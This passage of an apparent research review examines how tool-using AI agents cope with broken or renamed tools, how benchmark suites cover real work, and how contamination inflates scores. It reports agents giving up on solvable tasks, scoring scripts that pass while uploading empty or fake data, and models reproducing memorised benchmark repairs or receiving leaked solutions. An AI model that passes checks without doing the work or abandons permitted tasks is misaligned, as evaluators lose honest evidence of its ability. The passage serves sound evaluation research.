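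The two models differed most in how they used feedback. In one case, the distance tool returned an error message that it now required mode 3. The RL model repeated the call with mode 3. The SFT model invented an explanation about main points and sub-points, then looked up a phone number. In another test, a tool that had returned half the ticket price now returned a tenth of it. The SFT model wrote down the right calculation for one ticket, 18.8 / 0.1, but answered 94 instead of 188. Dividing by 0.2, a factor used for child tickets in training, would have given 94.

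Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to the training methods. The SFT examples contained only successful calls, so the model could learn to continue a familiar sequence whatever the tools returned. The RL model made mistakes during training, received error codes and got a lower reward when its answer was wrong. This exposure to failed calls may matter as much as the training method itself.

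This explanation works less well for renamed tools. Lv and colleagues argue that RL made the model read tool descriptions, while SFT taught it to rely on names. But the names stayed the same throughout both kinds of training, so a model could have got full reward by memorising them. The model with no further training also lost 24% of its score when codes replaced the tool names, slightly more than the 21% that the SFT model lost. SFT therefore may not have created the dependence on names. RL may have taught the model to read descriptions, or it may have improved lookups while disturbing the model's existing ability to read them less than SFT did. RL used a much lower learning rate than SFT, which makes each adjustment to the model smaller.

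### Why reversing the ring was different

When the ring runs backwards, a name leads to a phone number, a phone number to coordinates, and coordinates to a name. Finding coordinates now takes one call from a phone number, down from two, and two calls from a name, up from one. The tool descriptions give the new links, but both models often acted as if the old ones still existed.

The reversal makes the learned sequence of calls wrong, which a new name does not. RL rewarded the old order as consistently as the SFT examples demonstrated it, so neither required the model to work out the order afresh. In *ALPINE*'s terms, the graph has new edges, but the model still follows the ones in its training paths.

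When a new tool did the work of two old ones, the RL model sometimes used it instead of its old sequence, while the SFT model almost never did. But the old sequence still worked in that test, so a model could succeed without changing its plan.

Part of the loss on the reversed ring would probably have occurred without any training on the old order, since the model with no further training also lost 31% of its score. Both trained models lost 52% but still solved about twice as many tasks as that model, so training helped overall, even though less of its benefit carried over. The SFT result was also unstable. In the last quarter of training, accuracy rose from 15.1% to 39.7% on the reversed ring but moved by less than a percentage point on the unchanged test. Because this was one run of one small model, it can show that both methods failed badly on this change, but not which method copes better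 with it.

### Which changes do the most damage?

Two newer benchmarks compare the effects of different kinds of change across more models, though mostly within a single tool call. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and drew 16 tools from a local set of 40. The average success rate was 97.9% when nothing had changed. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 kinds of change to 199 tasks and tested 21 models, nearly all of them with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the average fall in success, in percentage points.

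| Change | ToolRobustBench | AgentRobustBench |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the user's request | 20.6 | Under 5 |
| Tool names and descriptions | 6.1 | Under 5 when reworded, about 40 when misleading |
| Duplicate or similar tools added | Counted with names | 10 to 20 |
| Failures while a tool runs | 29.1 | About 30 |
| Missing, corrupted or conflicting results | 52.4 | Not tested as a group |

AgentRobustBench and ToolRobustBench have different results for altered requests because they altered the requests in different ways. AgentRobustBench used typing errors and paraphrases, while ToolRobustBench also included incomplete or contradictory requests. In both benchmarks, changes that preserve the meaning have little effect on performance. Performance drops sharply when information is missing or misleading, such as when a tool has "Fast" in its name but its description gives a slower response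 time.

These results are useful to anyone deploying an agent, but they provide little evidence about planning, because choosing a tool by its name when the description contradicts it is a reading error. Some of these errors are easy to fix. When Zheng and colleagues put familiar names beside the altered ones, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 21 to 30 out of 30.

### Training on tools that break

If agents fail because their training data lacks certain cases, adding those cases should help. Lv and colleagues tried this with perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning with about 30% of the examples altered. Some altered examples contain unexpected feedback followed by the right correction. Others contain an error that no available tool can get around, followed by a refusal. The rest use renamed tools and reworded descriptions.

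The clearest effect was on how often the model refused when a necessary tool failed and nothing could replace it. Before any further training, it refused 12.2% of the time. Ordinary SFT lowered this to 0.2%, because the clean examples had taught the model that every task has an answer. Training with altered examples raised the rate to 99.6%. Examples of fatal errors alone raised it to 99.2%, but the rate was only 1.7% with examples of other unexpected feedback alone and 2.1% with renamed tools alone.

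The model learned to refuse almost perfectly only when its training included examples of refusal. Training it to recover from one kind of bad feedback didn't teach it to stop after another. The 99.6% result also no longer tests the model on a held-out kind of problem, since training had included errors with no way around them. It shows that the model learned what to do after a certain kind of message, which is easier than working out whether a goal is reachable. A better test would be a request that lacks an essential fact and produces no error message. Lv and colleagues built such tasks but reported the effect of altered training only for fatal errors.

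Training with renamed tools alone may have helped the model on the reversed ring. In the summary results, it cut the SFT model's loss there from 28.0% to 10.6%. If these figures are right, practice at reading unfamiliar descriptions helped the model find a new order of calls, even though none of the altered examples was meant to teach that. But in the detailed results, the SFT model's loss is 43 points, or 52% of its score. Neither figure matches 28.0%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

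Zhou and colleagues tried a similar approach with RL. They borrowed domain randomisation from robotics, where developers vary a simulator's conditions so that a robot is less likely to face unfamiliar conditions in the real world. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 tasks with altered requests, added tools or misleading descriptions. They left runtime errors out of the training to see whether any benefit would carry over to them. The scores below are derived from their published averages.

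| Further training | Unchanged tasks | Misleading tool information | Runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 16.2% | 37.1% |
| SFT on clean examples | 59.8% | 15.5% | 2.1% |
| RL on clean examples | 63.8% | 18.8% | 32.3% |
| RL on altered examples | 64.3% | 31.2% | 41.2% |

Compared with RL on clean examples, randomised training raised scores by 12.4 points on misleading information and 8.9 on runtime errors. Zhou and colleagues call the gain on runtime errors their most surprising finding. However, more than half of that gain restores performance lost during clean RL, since the original model scored 37.1%. SFT on clean examples did far more harm than clean RL, and the resulting model almost never recovered from an error. The OpenAgent result supports the same conclusion.

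The gain on runtime errors also came more from persistence than from planning. The randomised model gave up without making another call in about 240 of its runs, down from 380, but it made slightly more wrong calls. Retrying when an airline site times out is useful, but an agent can do it without considering what the action will lead to.

Another experiment measured how much it helps to include the specific kind of change being tested in the training data. Training on altered requests and added tools raised accuracy on misleading descriptions from 18.8% to 23.0%. When a training set of the same size also included misleading descriptions, accuracy reached 30.3%. Training only on the related changes therefore produced a little over a third of the full improvement.

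### When the usual route is blocked

A permanently broken tool tests planning better because the agent has to find another sequence of actions. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 327 shopping tasks and a set of 1,665 tools. The agent can't see the full list, so it has to search for tools using either the information it has or the information it wants. The shortest solution to each task takes five to nine different calls.

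In the harder versions, software replaces tools on the known solution routes with ones that return an error, return a wrong value without warning, or do something related but different. At least one working route always remains. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks with no tools replaced, about 30% when only one working route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with no tools replaced, solving 77.1%.

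In failed runs, agents often seemed to have a way to continue but didn't use it. When tools were blocked, 71% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs came after the agent had found a tool that would have moved it forward. Across the ten models, those that searched backwards from the goal more often tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.80. This fits the idea that success here requires looking ahead, although stronger models may search backwards and succeed for separate reasons.

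GPT-5.4 also gave up in about four-fifths of its failures under blocking, even though its instructions said that every task had a solution. The fine-tuned models in OpenAgent had the opposite fault. Teaching agents to refuse after an error would fix that fault but could make them give up too early more often, unless they can also tell whether there is another way to complete the task.

The fall to 11.4% reflects the longer route as well as the need to replan, because more steps give the agent more chances to make a mistake. If errors compounded at a constant rate per step, a route about 3.3 times as long would be enough to lower a 51.9% success rate to 11.4%. Liu and colleagues could separate the two effects by also testing agents on the same long route with no broken tools. Any difference in success rate between the two tests would then come from having to notice the failure and change course.

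ToolMaze distinguishes failures that need a new route from failures that only need a retry. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) created 400 tasks with 270 tools and gave each task four kinds of failure. A quarter of the tasks have only one route, so the agent should stop if a tool on that route stays broken. The table shows two models' success rates with and without a prompt that warns that tools might fail and advises how to recover.

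| Failure | Way to recover | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None needed | 77.0% | Not used | 71.3% | Not used |
| One error message | Retry | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| An error every time | Another route, or stop | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| One wrong result | Notice it, then retry | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
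| A wrong result every time | Notice it, then change route or stop | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

When a retry was enough, the one-sentence warning removed almost all of the drop in Claude's score, so that drop is not evidence that Claude plans poorly. When the error was permanent, Claude remained 37.5 points below its normal score even with the warning. This is better evidence of difficulty with replanning, although part of the difficulty is recognising that a task has become impossible.

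Wrong results that came without an error message did the most damage, because the agent first had to notice that something had failed. In PlanBench-XL, GPT-5.4 used the value from a silently broken tool in a later call 56% of the time. An agent that does this might still be planning well from the information it believes.

A fault in ToolMaze's harness may also affect its scores. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that when a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but kept them all in the record, so the model could continue as if all of them had run. The fault also affects tasks with no planned failure, so it can't fully explain the falls in score. Newer models may also recover better from failures.

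### Are the changed tasks just harder?

Zhou and colleagues partly answer the objection that real tools rarely fail in the ways these tests simulate. They link each of their 22 changes to a reported software fault or a published study. In one reported case, OpenAI's agent software froze when two servers offered tools with the same name. Lv and colleagues replaced their invented distance tool with a live mapping service and retrained their models. They found similar patterns for renamed tools and bad feedback, but didn't repeat the test with the reversed ring.

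A fault can occur in real use and still be rare. AgentRobustBench makes the first call fail in every test of runtime errors. If such errors affected 2% of real tasks, a 30-point fall in success on those tasks would lower the overall success rate by only 0.6 points. Artificial faults can also be easier to handle than real ones. PlanBench-XL's example of a silent fault is a refund status of "tuna", which an agent is more likely to notice than a plausible wrong answer.

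Scoring can also count a sensible response as a failure. AgentRobustBench gives credit only if the agent makes another, correct call after the error, even when the error is a denial of access. An agent that reports the problem to the user gets no credit, although ToolMaze and OpenAgent would reward it for stopping if there were no other way forward. Some responses to runtime errors are therefore scored as failures because benchmarks differ on what an agent should do.

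More seriously, the change may make the task harder, or impossible, for anyone. Zheng and colleagues checked this for the hardest group of cases in ToolRobustBench, in which part of the returned information was missing. A person judged whether the remaining information was enough to recover the right answer, at least partly. It was enough in all 20 lightly altered cases, 14 of 20 moderately altered ones and 7 of 20 heavily altered ones.

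Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' failures aren't due to unrecoverable tasks. That is true for the light changes, where every sampled case was recoverable but none of the seven models solved more than half of the full set. It isn't true for the heavy changes, because most of the sampled cases there were unrecoverable even by a generous standard, so failing them is almost no evidence about a model's ability.

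PlanBench-XL always leaves a working route, so its changed tasks can be solved, but they may still be harder than the originals. To control for difficulty, evaluators could give the original and changed tasks to people, or to a search program that has never used either set of tools. If they solve both equally often, extra difficulty can't explain an agent's lower score on the changed tasks. OpenAgent's untrained model is a rough control. When tools returned nothing, it lost about a third of its score, as did both trained models, so the drop probably has little to do with what training covered.

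The best way to control for training coverage would be to train one copy of a model on the original ring of lookups and another on the reversed ring, then test each copy on both. If the reversed ring is inherently harder, both copies will do worse on it. If the drop in performance comes from training coverage, each copy will do worse on the ring it didn't train on. An agent that works out the order from the tool descriptions should do about equally well on both.

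## Which tasks do public benchmark suites cover?

Evaluators measure benchmark coverage by comparing a test suite with the work it is meant to represent. Many suites publish their tasks, and often their scoring code, so outsiders can make this comparison more easily than they can train two copies of a model, which takes access they rarely have. The result depends heavily on what the evaluator counts.

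### Counting job families and activities

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. They built two taxonomies from O\*NET, a US government database of the work done in 1,016 occupations. The domain taxonomy has 23 job families, such as management and legal work. The skill taxonomy has 41 activities that recur across jobs, such as getting information and working with computers.

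The researchers used GPT-5 to label tasks with every job family and activity they involved, based on the tasks' instructions. To save money, they labeled only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks, sampling large benchmarks until further tasks added few new categories. Human annotators agreed with the labels about 90% of the time.

Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the domain taxonomy and 85.4% of the skill taxonomy. Wang and colleagues say skill coverage is higher because one task can count towards several activities while belonging to a narrow occupational setting. For instance, drafting a letter about a contract might count only as legal work in the domain taxonomy, but as getting information, analysing it and communicating with someone in the skill taxonomy.

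The percentages correspond to 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 activities, and one task is enough to mark a whole category as covered. Legal work, for example, counts as covered although only 0.3% of the examples fall under it. The job families also contain 743 occupations that involve computer work, and the 56.5% figure doesn't show how many of those the tasks represent.

Measured coverage also depends on how benchmarks are mapped to activities. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, mapped 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found that they exercised only 24. This is lower coverage than Wang and colleagues found with a tenth as many benchmarks. Hudson classified each benchmark as a whole by what it mainly measures. Wang and colleagues counted every activity that GPT-5 found in a single task, and they also included two suites about physical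 work.

Neither count is much evidence about planning. More than 300 of Hudson's benchmarks fall under "making decisions and solving problems", a label broad enough to include both a multiple-choice question and the Lisbon trip. TravelPlanner and DeepPlanning are designed to test planning, but TravelPlanner covers two job families and DeepPlanning covers one.

### Instructions that never apply

An agent skill is a document of reusable instructions for a kind of job, such as editing spreadsheets. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) divide these documents into separate rules and check which ones apply during an agent's run. One rule is to use Excel formulas when adding calculated values to a spreadsheet. A run covers this rule if the agent adds a calculated value, even if it doesn't use a formula.

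Tan and colleagues applied this measure to SkillsBench, which has 87 tasks and 202 skill documents. A language model proposed rules and people corrected them, leaving 4,283 rules. Another model then checked which rules the runs of five agents covered. On average, the runs covered between 38.7% and 45.5% of the rules, depending on the agent.

Success rates did not predict coverage well. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 53% of the tasks and OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 33%, but both covered about 44% of the rules. The model's judgments about coverage matched human judgments in 88.6% of sampled cases, so differences of a few points between agents don't mean much.

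Successful runs covered more than failed ones, but still only 50% to 61%. These figures must use a different kind of average from the overall ones. For two of the agents, overall coverage is lower than coverage in both successful and failed runs, but it would fall between them if all three figures used the same average.

A skill document for rebooking trips might tell the agent to look for another route if an airline refuses a change. A suite in which no airline refuses a change would leave that rule untested, however many trips it contained. Measuring coverage against the document's rules would reveal this gap, but if the document didn't mention refused changes, a suite could reach full coverage without including any.

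### Gaps between easy and hard tasks

A suite can also have no tasks at some levels of difficulty. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each task's difficulty from many models' results. They then place the tasks on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and find the longest stretch with no tasks.

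Suppose a suite's tasks have difficulties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The largest gap is between 0.3 and 0.6. If a new model is better than the old one only on tasks with difficulties between 0.35 and 0.55, the two will have the same expected score on the suite.

Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves over a range no wider than the largest gap, even unlimited repeat runs of the suite may not reveal the improvement, because the whole range may lie inside that gap. A wider range must include at least one task, so enough repeats will reveal the improvement.

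Sun and colleagues examined 25 benchmarks, eight of which have a gap of at least 0.10. In SWE-bench-Mini, a set of 50 software repairs, the largest gap is 0.149, and the five largest together take up 47% of the scale. Small suites tend to have larger gaps, but size isn't the only cause. HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, has a gap of 0.165, while GAIA, a general assistance suite with 165 tasks, has a gap of 0.051. These comparisons are rough because Sun and colleagues fitted a separate scale for each benchmark.

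Two tasks can also have the same difficulty score for different reasons. One may involve a long, confusing document, and the other an early choice that the agent can't undo. A suite could cover every difficulty level with tasks of the first kind and still not test planning.

### Requirements that no test checks

A task may require several dependent steps that its scorer doesn't check. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) compare what a task requires an agent to produce with what the score checks. They call an unchecked requirement an evaluation gap if it comes from the task materials or the benchmark's own claims, and a scope boundary if it comes only from wider workplace practice, such as a manager signing off a report. A scope boundary limits what people can conclude from the score but isn't a fault in the benchmark.

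Hua and colleagues audited 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. In these tasks, agents connect business and cloud services. One task requires a script that uploads a file of users to simulated cloud storage. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file of the right form in the right place, but none compares the uploaded rows with the original file. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts, which uploaded five made-up users, uploaded only the first row, and scrambled the email addresses, respectively. All three passed every test. When they added a check of the rows, all three failed and the reference solution still passed.

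The researchers concluded that in 13 of the 25 tasks, an agent could get data from the source wrong and still pass. They confirmed this for two tasks by running altered scripts and judged the others from the test code. Two of the researchers separately judged how fully the tests checked the data and agreed on 21 of the 25 tasks, so some cases were debatable. The audit did not measure how often agents pass this way.

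The most worrying case for a test of planning is a task about archiving support tickets. The agent is supposed to collect the tickets, work out which ones met their deadlines and upload the results, but a script that uploaded an empty table without looking at the tickets passed all 14 tests. Because an agent can pass without doing most of the dependent steps in the instructions, anyone auditing a suite for planning has to read the scoring code as well as the instructions.

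### An audit for planning

Wang and colleagues list three sources of complexity in a task: the number of steps, how the steps depend on one another, and how uncertain or changeable the situation is. They mainly measure the number of steps, because the other two, which matter most for planning, are hard to estimate from task descriptions.

The table shows how an audit could record them for a small invented suite. "Dependent steps" is the length of the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. "Branching" gives the options at the main choice and how many of them can still lead to the goal. The next column shows whether a sensible first plan fails during the task, so that the agent needs a different sequence of actions and not just a retry.

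| Subject | Task | Dependent steps | Branching | New plan after a failure? | Solvable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Rebook the Lisbon trip for at most €300 extra | 5 | 2 flights, 1 within budget | No | Yes |
| Law | Copy a contract's notice period into a letter | 2 | 1 option | No | Yes |
| Medicine | Add a patient's latest blood test to their record | 3 | 1 option | No | Yes |
| Accounting | Add up March's invoices and record the total | 3 | 1 option | No | Yes |
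| Software | Rename a function in 40 files | 2 | 1 option | No | Yes |
| Recruitment | Book an interview when three people are free | 2 | 4 times, all suitable | No | Yes |
| Shopping | Buy the cheapest printer that prints on both sides | 3 | 6 printers, 1 correct | No | Yes |
| Teaching | Write a quiz on a chapter and post it | 3 | Many, most of them suitable | No | Yes |
| Shipping | Send a parcel by Friday, although the usual courier will reject the address | 6 | 2 couriers, 1 works | Yes | Yes |
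| Banking | Close an account today, although the rules forbid it while a payment is pending | 2 | None works | No, the agent should refuse | No |

The suite's ten tasks cover ten subjects, so it would do very well on a count of subjects. But only the parcel task requires the agent to change its plan, so an agent that never did so could score 90%. The Lisbon trip is the only other task in which an attractive early choice can ruin the result, and an agent that failed both tasks could still score 80%.

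Neither the number of actions nor the number of options is a good guide to how much planning a task requires. Renaming the function takes at least 40 edits but only two dependent steps, because the agent can make the edits in any order. The printer task has more options than the Lisbon trip, but the agent can compare prices and features without working out what each purchase would lead to.

Adding subjects could make the suite look better but weaken it as a test of planning. Ten more tasks like the legal one, each in a new subject, would double the number of subjects but halve the share of tasks that require a changed plan, to 5%. By contrast, PlanBench-XL covers only shopping, but its harder versions often require a changed plan.

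### What public files can show

An evaluator can usually count the steps that depend on earlier ones if the public files include the tool definitions, a reference solution and the scoring code. But the reference solution may not be the shortest route. Recorded runs sometimes show agents taking a shortcut, such as finding a published answer instead of working it out.

Branching takes more work to assess because tool definitions show which calls an agent can make, but not which ones lead to a dead end. If the benchmark's files include a working simulation, evaluators can try the options themselves or have a search program do it. For a task on a live website, they must rely mostly on recorded runs, which show only the options that agents tried.

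The files can also show that a task contains a failure that calls for a new plan, but the recorded runs are needed to tell whether a particular agent had to replan. In the parcel task, an agent that happens to try the second courier first never sees the rejection. It should pass, but its run gives no evidence that it can change a plan. Evaluators could report success separately for the runs in which the first plan failed, much as Tan and colleagues separate rules that never applied from rules that the agent followed.

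A working reference solution or one legitimate successful run shows that a task is solvable. To mark a task as impossible, an evaluator can't rely on failed runs, however many there are, and needs an argument from the rules or, in a formal domain such as Blocksworld, a planner that can prove that no plan exists.

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) provides much of the material for such audits. It combines results for 11,891 tasks from 30 benchmarks with task descriptions, occupation codes and, where available, the result of each check. An evaluator could use it to count occupations or look for difficulty gaps without running any agents. The fields the paper describes don't include dependent steps, replanning or solvability, so an auditor would have to add those. The collection also includes full records of new runs on six benchmarks, in which five models, including GPT-5 and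 Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted each task once. It leaves out some of the original task content because of licences and access rules.

In HarveyAI-Lab, one of those six benchmarks, failed runs are weak evidence about whether a task can be solved. The benchmark has 1,000 legal tasks with an average of 60 checks each, and an agent has to pass every check. Only eight or nine of 5,000 attempts (0.17%) succeeded, so at least 990 tasks went unsolved. Those tasks may be hard, but another language model judges every check and may have rejected correct answers. If the judge wrongly failed 1% of checks, independently of one another, it would reject about 45% of perfect answers to a task with 60 checks.

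## Can outsiders tell whether a benchmark task was covered in training?

Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a model practised similar tasks in training, because the developers of most frontier models keep their training data private. They can often work out how much planning a benchmark's tasks require from its public files. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) faced the problem of private training data in *OODBench*, when they wanted to test image-reading models on unfamiliar material. Most leading models of this kind are closed or released with only their parameters, so the researchers had to rely on indirect signs of what training had covered.

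Benchmark scores can't fill the gap. Suppose training covered a share *c* of a suite's tasks, and an agent solves a fraction *a* of the covered tasks and a fraction *g* of the others. Its score is

*S* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*g*.

An outsider who knows only *S* can't tell whether an agent has broad ability or broad training data. For example, two agents might each solve every task their training covered in a suite of 100. For the first, training covered 75 tasks, and it solves 5 of the other 25 (*g* = 20%). For the second, training covered only 20, and it solves 60 of the other 80 (*g* = 75%). Both agents score 80%, although the second has much broader ability.

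Testing on more suites doesn't help, because each one adds a score and a new unknown share *c*. Even if *a* and *g* were the same for every suite, ten suites would give ten scores and twelve unknowns. To tell the two explanations apart, an outsider needs evidence about the training data, or behaviour that is unlikely in a model that never trained on the tasks.

Most available methods test for contamination, which is narrower than training coverage. A model may never have seen the Lisbon trip or an equivalent task in training, but may still have been trained on hundreds of tasks in which a cheap early purchase leads to a larger cost later. Finding no contamination therefore doesn't show that a task wasn't covered in training.

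### Searching open training data

Olmo 3 is one of the few capable language models with public training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all the data from Olmo 3's later training and a random 1% of the data from the first stage, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model everything needed to solve it. For example, one test item was to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different function that does the same thing.

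Their software converted each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. For each test item, it selected the training items with the most similar lists, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. When the model checked 100 candidates per item in each dataset, it found a duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Standard filters look mostly for shared wording, and no single one would have removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

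Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false matches could inflate the figures, since one match is enough to count an item. In a check against human labels, the judge accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that weren't duplicates. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have lowered that rate. Even at 1%, if errors were independent, 63% of items with no real duplicate would get at least one false match among 100 candidates. When the researchers counted only the closest match, the CodeForces figure was 28%.

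To measure the effect on scores, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on artificial duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, accuracy on the half without duplicates rose from 66% to as much as 88%. They call this shallow generalisation, because accuracy on a related test, TrueDetective, barely changed. That is weak evidence, because TrueDetective may have been too hard for Olmo 3 to show an improvement. It scored 28%, and guessing gives about 24%. Training on duplicates from MBPP, a set of programming problems, raised accuracy by 7 points on the other half of MBPP and by 12 points on HumanEval, a separate set. On a third benchmark, of logic puzzles, duplicates didn't improve accuracy on the other half.

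Because accuracy also rose on the other half, deleting the duplicated items from a suite may not leave a clean test. The researchers also mixed duplicates of MuSR items into ordinary training data, at a rate of 4 per 10,000 examples for each duplicated item. In three models, accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than without the duplicates. They call this rate realistic, but it comes from MBPP, and they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. The experiment shows that a small share of duplicates can raise scores, but not how much contamination has raised any released model's score.

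All of these benchmarks test coding or reasoning, not agents. The search also left out data from reinforcement learning environments, where agents get much of their practice with tools. A training task may be equivalent to an agent task but share hardly any words with it. For example, a training task about moving a conference to a cheaper hall with a high cleaning charge would teach the same lesson as the Lisbon trip, but a search for similar text would probably miss it.

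### Testing a closed model's memory

If a model is closed, outsiders can examine only its behaviour. Most studies of this question concern SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent gets a project's code and an issue (a user's report of a fault or a missing feature). Hidden tests then check the agent's repair. The issues and the original human repairs are public.

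In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the issue and the project's name, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3, the most accurate of the ten on SWE-bench Verified, named a correct file.

| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues without file paths or import statements |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
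| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular projects | 55% | 47% |

(The paper's summary gives 53% as the highest accuracy on the other projects, slightly lower than its chart.)

A model can answer correctly without remembering the task, just as someone who knows a project well can often guess which file handles logins. The evidence for memory is the gap between the rows, but that gap could have other causes. OpenAI's reviewers chose the tasks in SWE-bench Verified partly because their descriptions were clear, which may make the file easier to guess. The test can also miss tasks that were covered in training, since a model can know how to repair a fault without remembering the name of the file.

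Liang and colleagues also gave models the code just before each repair and asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 32% of the tasks, and o3-mini did so in 12%. A model could produce some of these changes without having seen them, because they are only a line or two long and have one obvious form. The test had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many matches skill alone would produce.

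### Comparing like with like

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, repeated the file test with better controls. They paired each benchmark task with a repair from the same project that wasn't in SWE-bench, matching the pairs on date, issue length and size of change. They dropped every pair in which either issue named the file. After one further exclusion, 100 of the 199 pairs remained. Each model could name up to three files.

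GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the controls, a gap of 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 23). For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gap was 7 points (−7 to 21). The result is inconclusive, as Yang and colleagues say, and doesn't show that there is no effect. If GPT-4.1's gap stayed at 10 points, the same method would need about 170 pairs to exclude zero, but the intervals widen when the calculation accounts for similarities among tasks from the same project.

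The benchmark issues might still be better written than the controls, which could produce a clear gap even if the model hadn't memorized the repairs. The control repairs were also public before GPT-4.1's training data ended, so the model could have learned both groups equally well and shown no gap.

Yang and colleagues also tried to measure how often models reproduced distinctive lines from the original repair, but their scorer failed a check against human reviewers. The reviewers identified five reproductions in a sample of answers. The scorer found one of these and flagged two answers that the reviewers had rejected. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about copying.

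The same study audited nine set-ups from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on coding, web, science and customer service benchmarks. For each, it checked whether solutions could have entered training, whether the agent could look them up during the test, and whether the harness could leak them. The auditors couldn't rule out any of the three for any set-up, though their rules counted missing evidence as unknown, not as a sign of safety. They confirmed leaks in four set-ups, all through the harness or other parts of the test software. They couldn't settle the training question for any set-up, because they didn't know whether each model's training data was recent enough to include the solutions.

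### Repeated answers and copied repairs

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, had Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine SWE-bench Verified problems five times each, in sessions that shared no history. The idea is that a remembered solution will be the same every time, while a solution that the model works out will vary. Song combines three measurements into a contamination score:

*C* = 0.5*r* + 0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.2(1 − *σ*).

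Here *r* is the average similarity to the original repair, *d* is how much the five answers differ from one another, and *σ* is how much their similarity to the original repair varies. Song treats 0.6 or more as a sign of contamination.

On two problems from the web framework Django, all five answers were identical and closely matched the original repair. The model had seen only the issue, not the code, and wrote them in about five seconds without any analysis. Memory is the most likely explanation. But the formula gives 0.5 to any set of identical answers, so they need only 20% similarity to the original repair to cross the threshold. A short repair with one natural form could easily reach that.

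Song reports that the score perfectly separated contaminated problems from genuine ones, but Song settled those labels after seeing how the model behaved. One of the three problems suspected beforehand scored only 0.51. Song calls that suspicion a false positive, although it concerned Claude Opus 4.5, which may have memorized something that its successor did not. The method would also miss contamination if a model had memorized the idea behind a repair but wrote the code differently each time.

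Benchmark builders can instead compare agents' finished work with the reference solutions. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE Atlas* for two new sets of coding tasks, one on writing tests and one on reorganising code, and found no clear sign of leaked solutions. Here too, an agent can produce similar code without having seen the solution, since 64% of the reorganising tasks specify the interface that the new code must have. Low similarity shows that the agent didn't copy the reference, but the agent could still have been trained on the same kind of task.

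### Disguising the code

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, changed the tasks so that memory would help less. Their software rewords the issue, renames files and functions, reorders definitions and rewrites some of the code near the fault, without changing what the program does. On SWE-bench Verified, this lowered success by 6.0 points for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 8.4 for GPT-5.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. Renaming did the most damage, and agents spent most of their extra actions finding their way around the code. (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points, but on 300 tasks chosen because they showed the strongest signs of leakage.)

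To check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. This is the right kind of control, but the sample is small. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. The same drop here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

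The disguise also removes knowledge that isn't contamination. An experienced Django developer would slow down too if every familiar name changed. The drop in success therefore measures reliance on familiarity with the code, which a model may have gained from the benchmark's own tasks, the project's documentation or the many programs that use it. Most of the tasks solved before the disguise were still solved after it, but that would also happen with a model trained on the same kinds of repair elsewhere.

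### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

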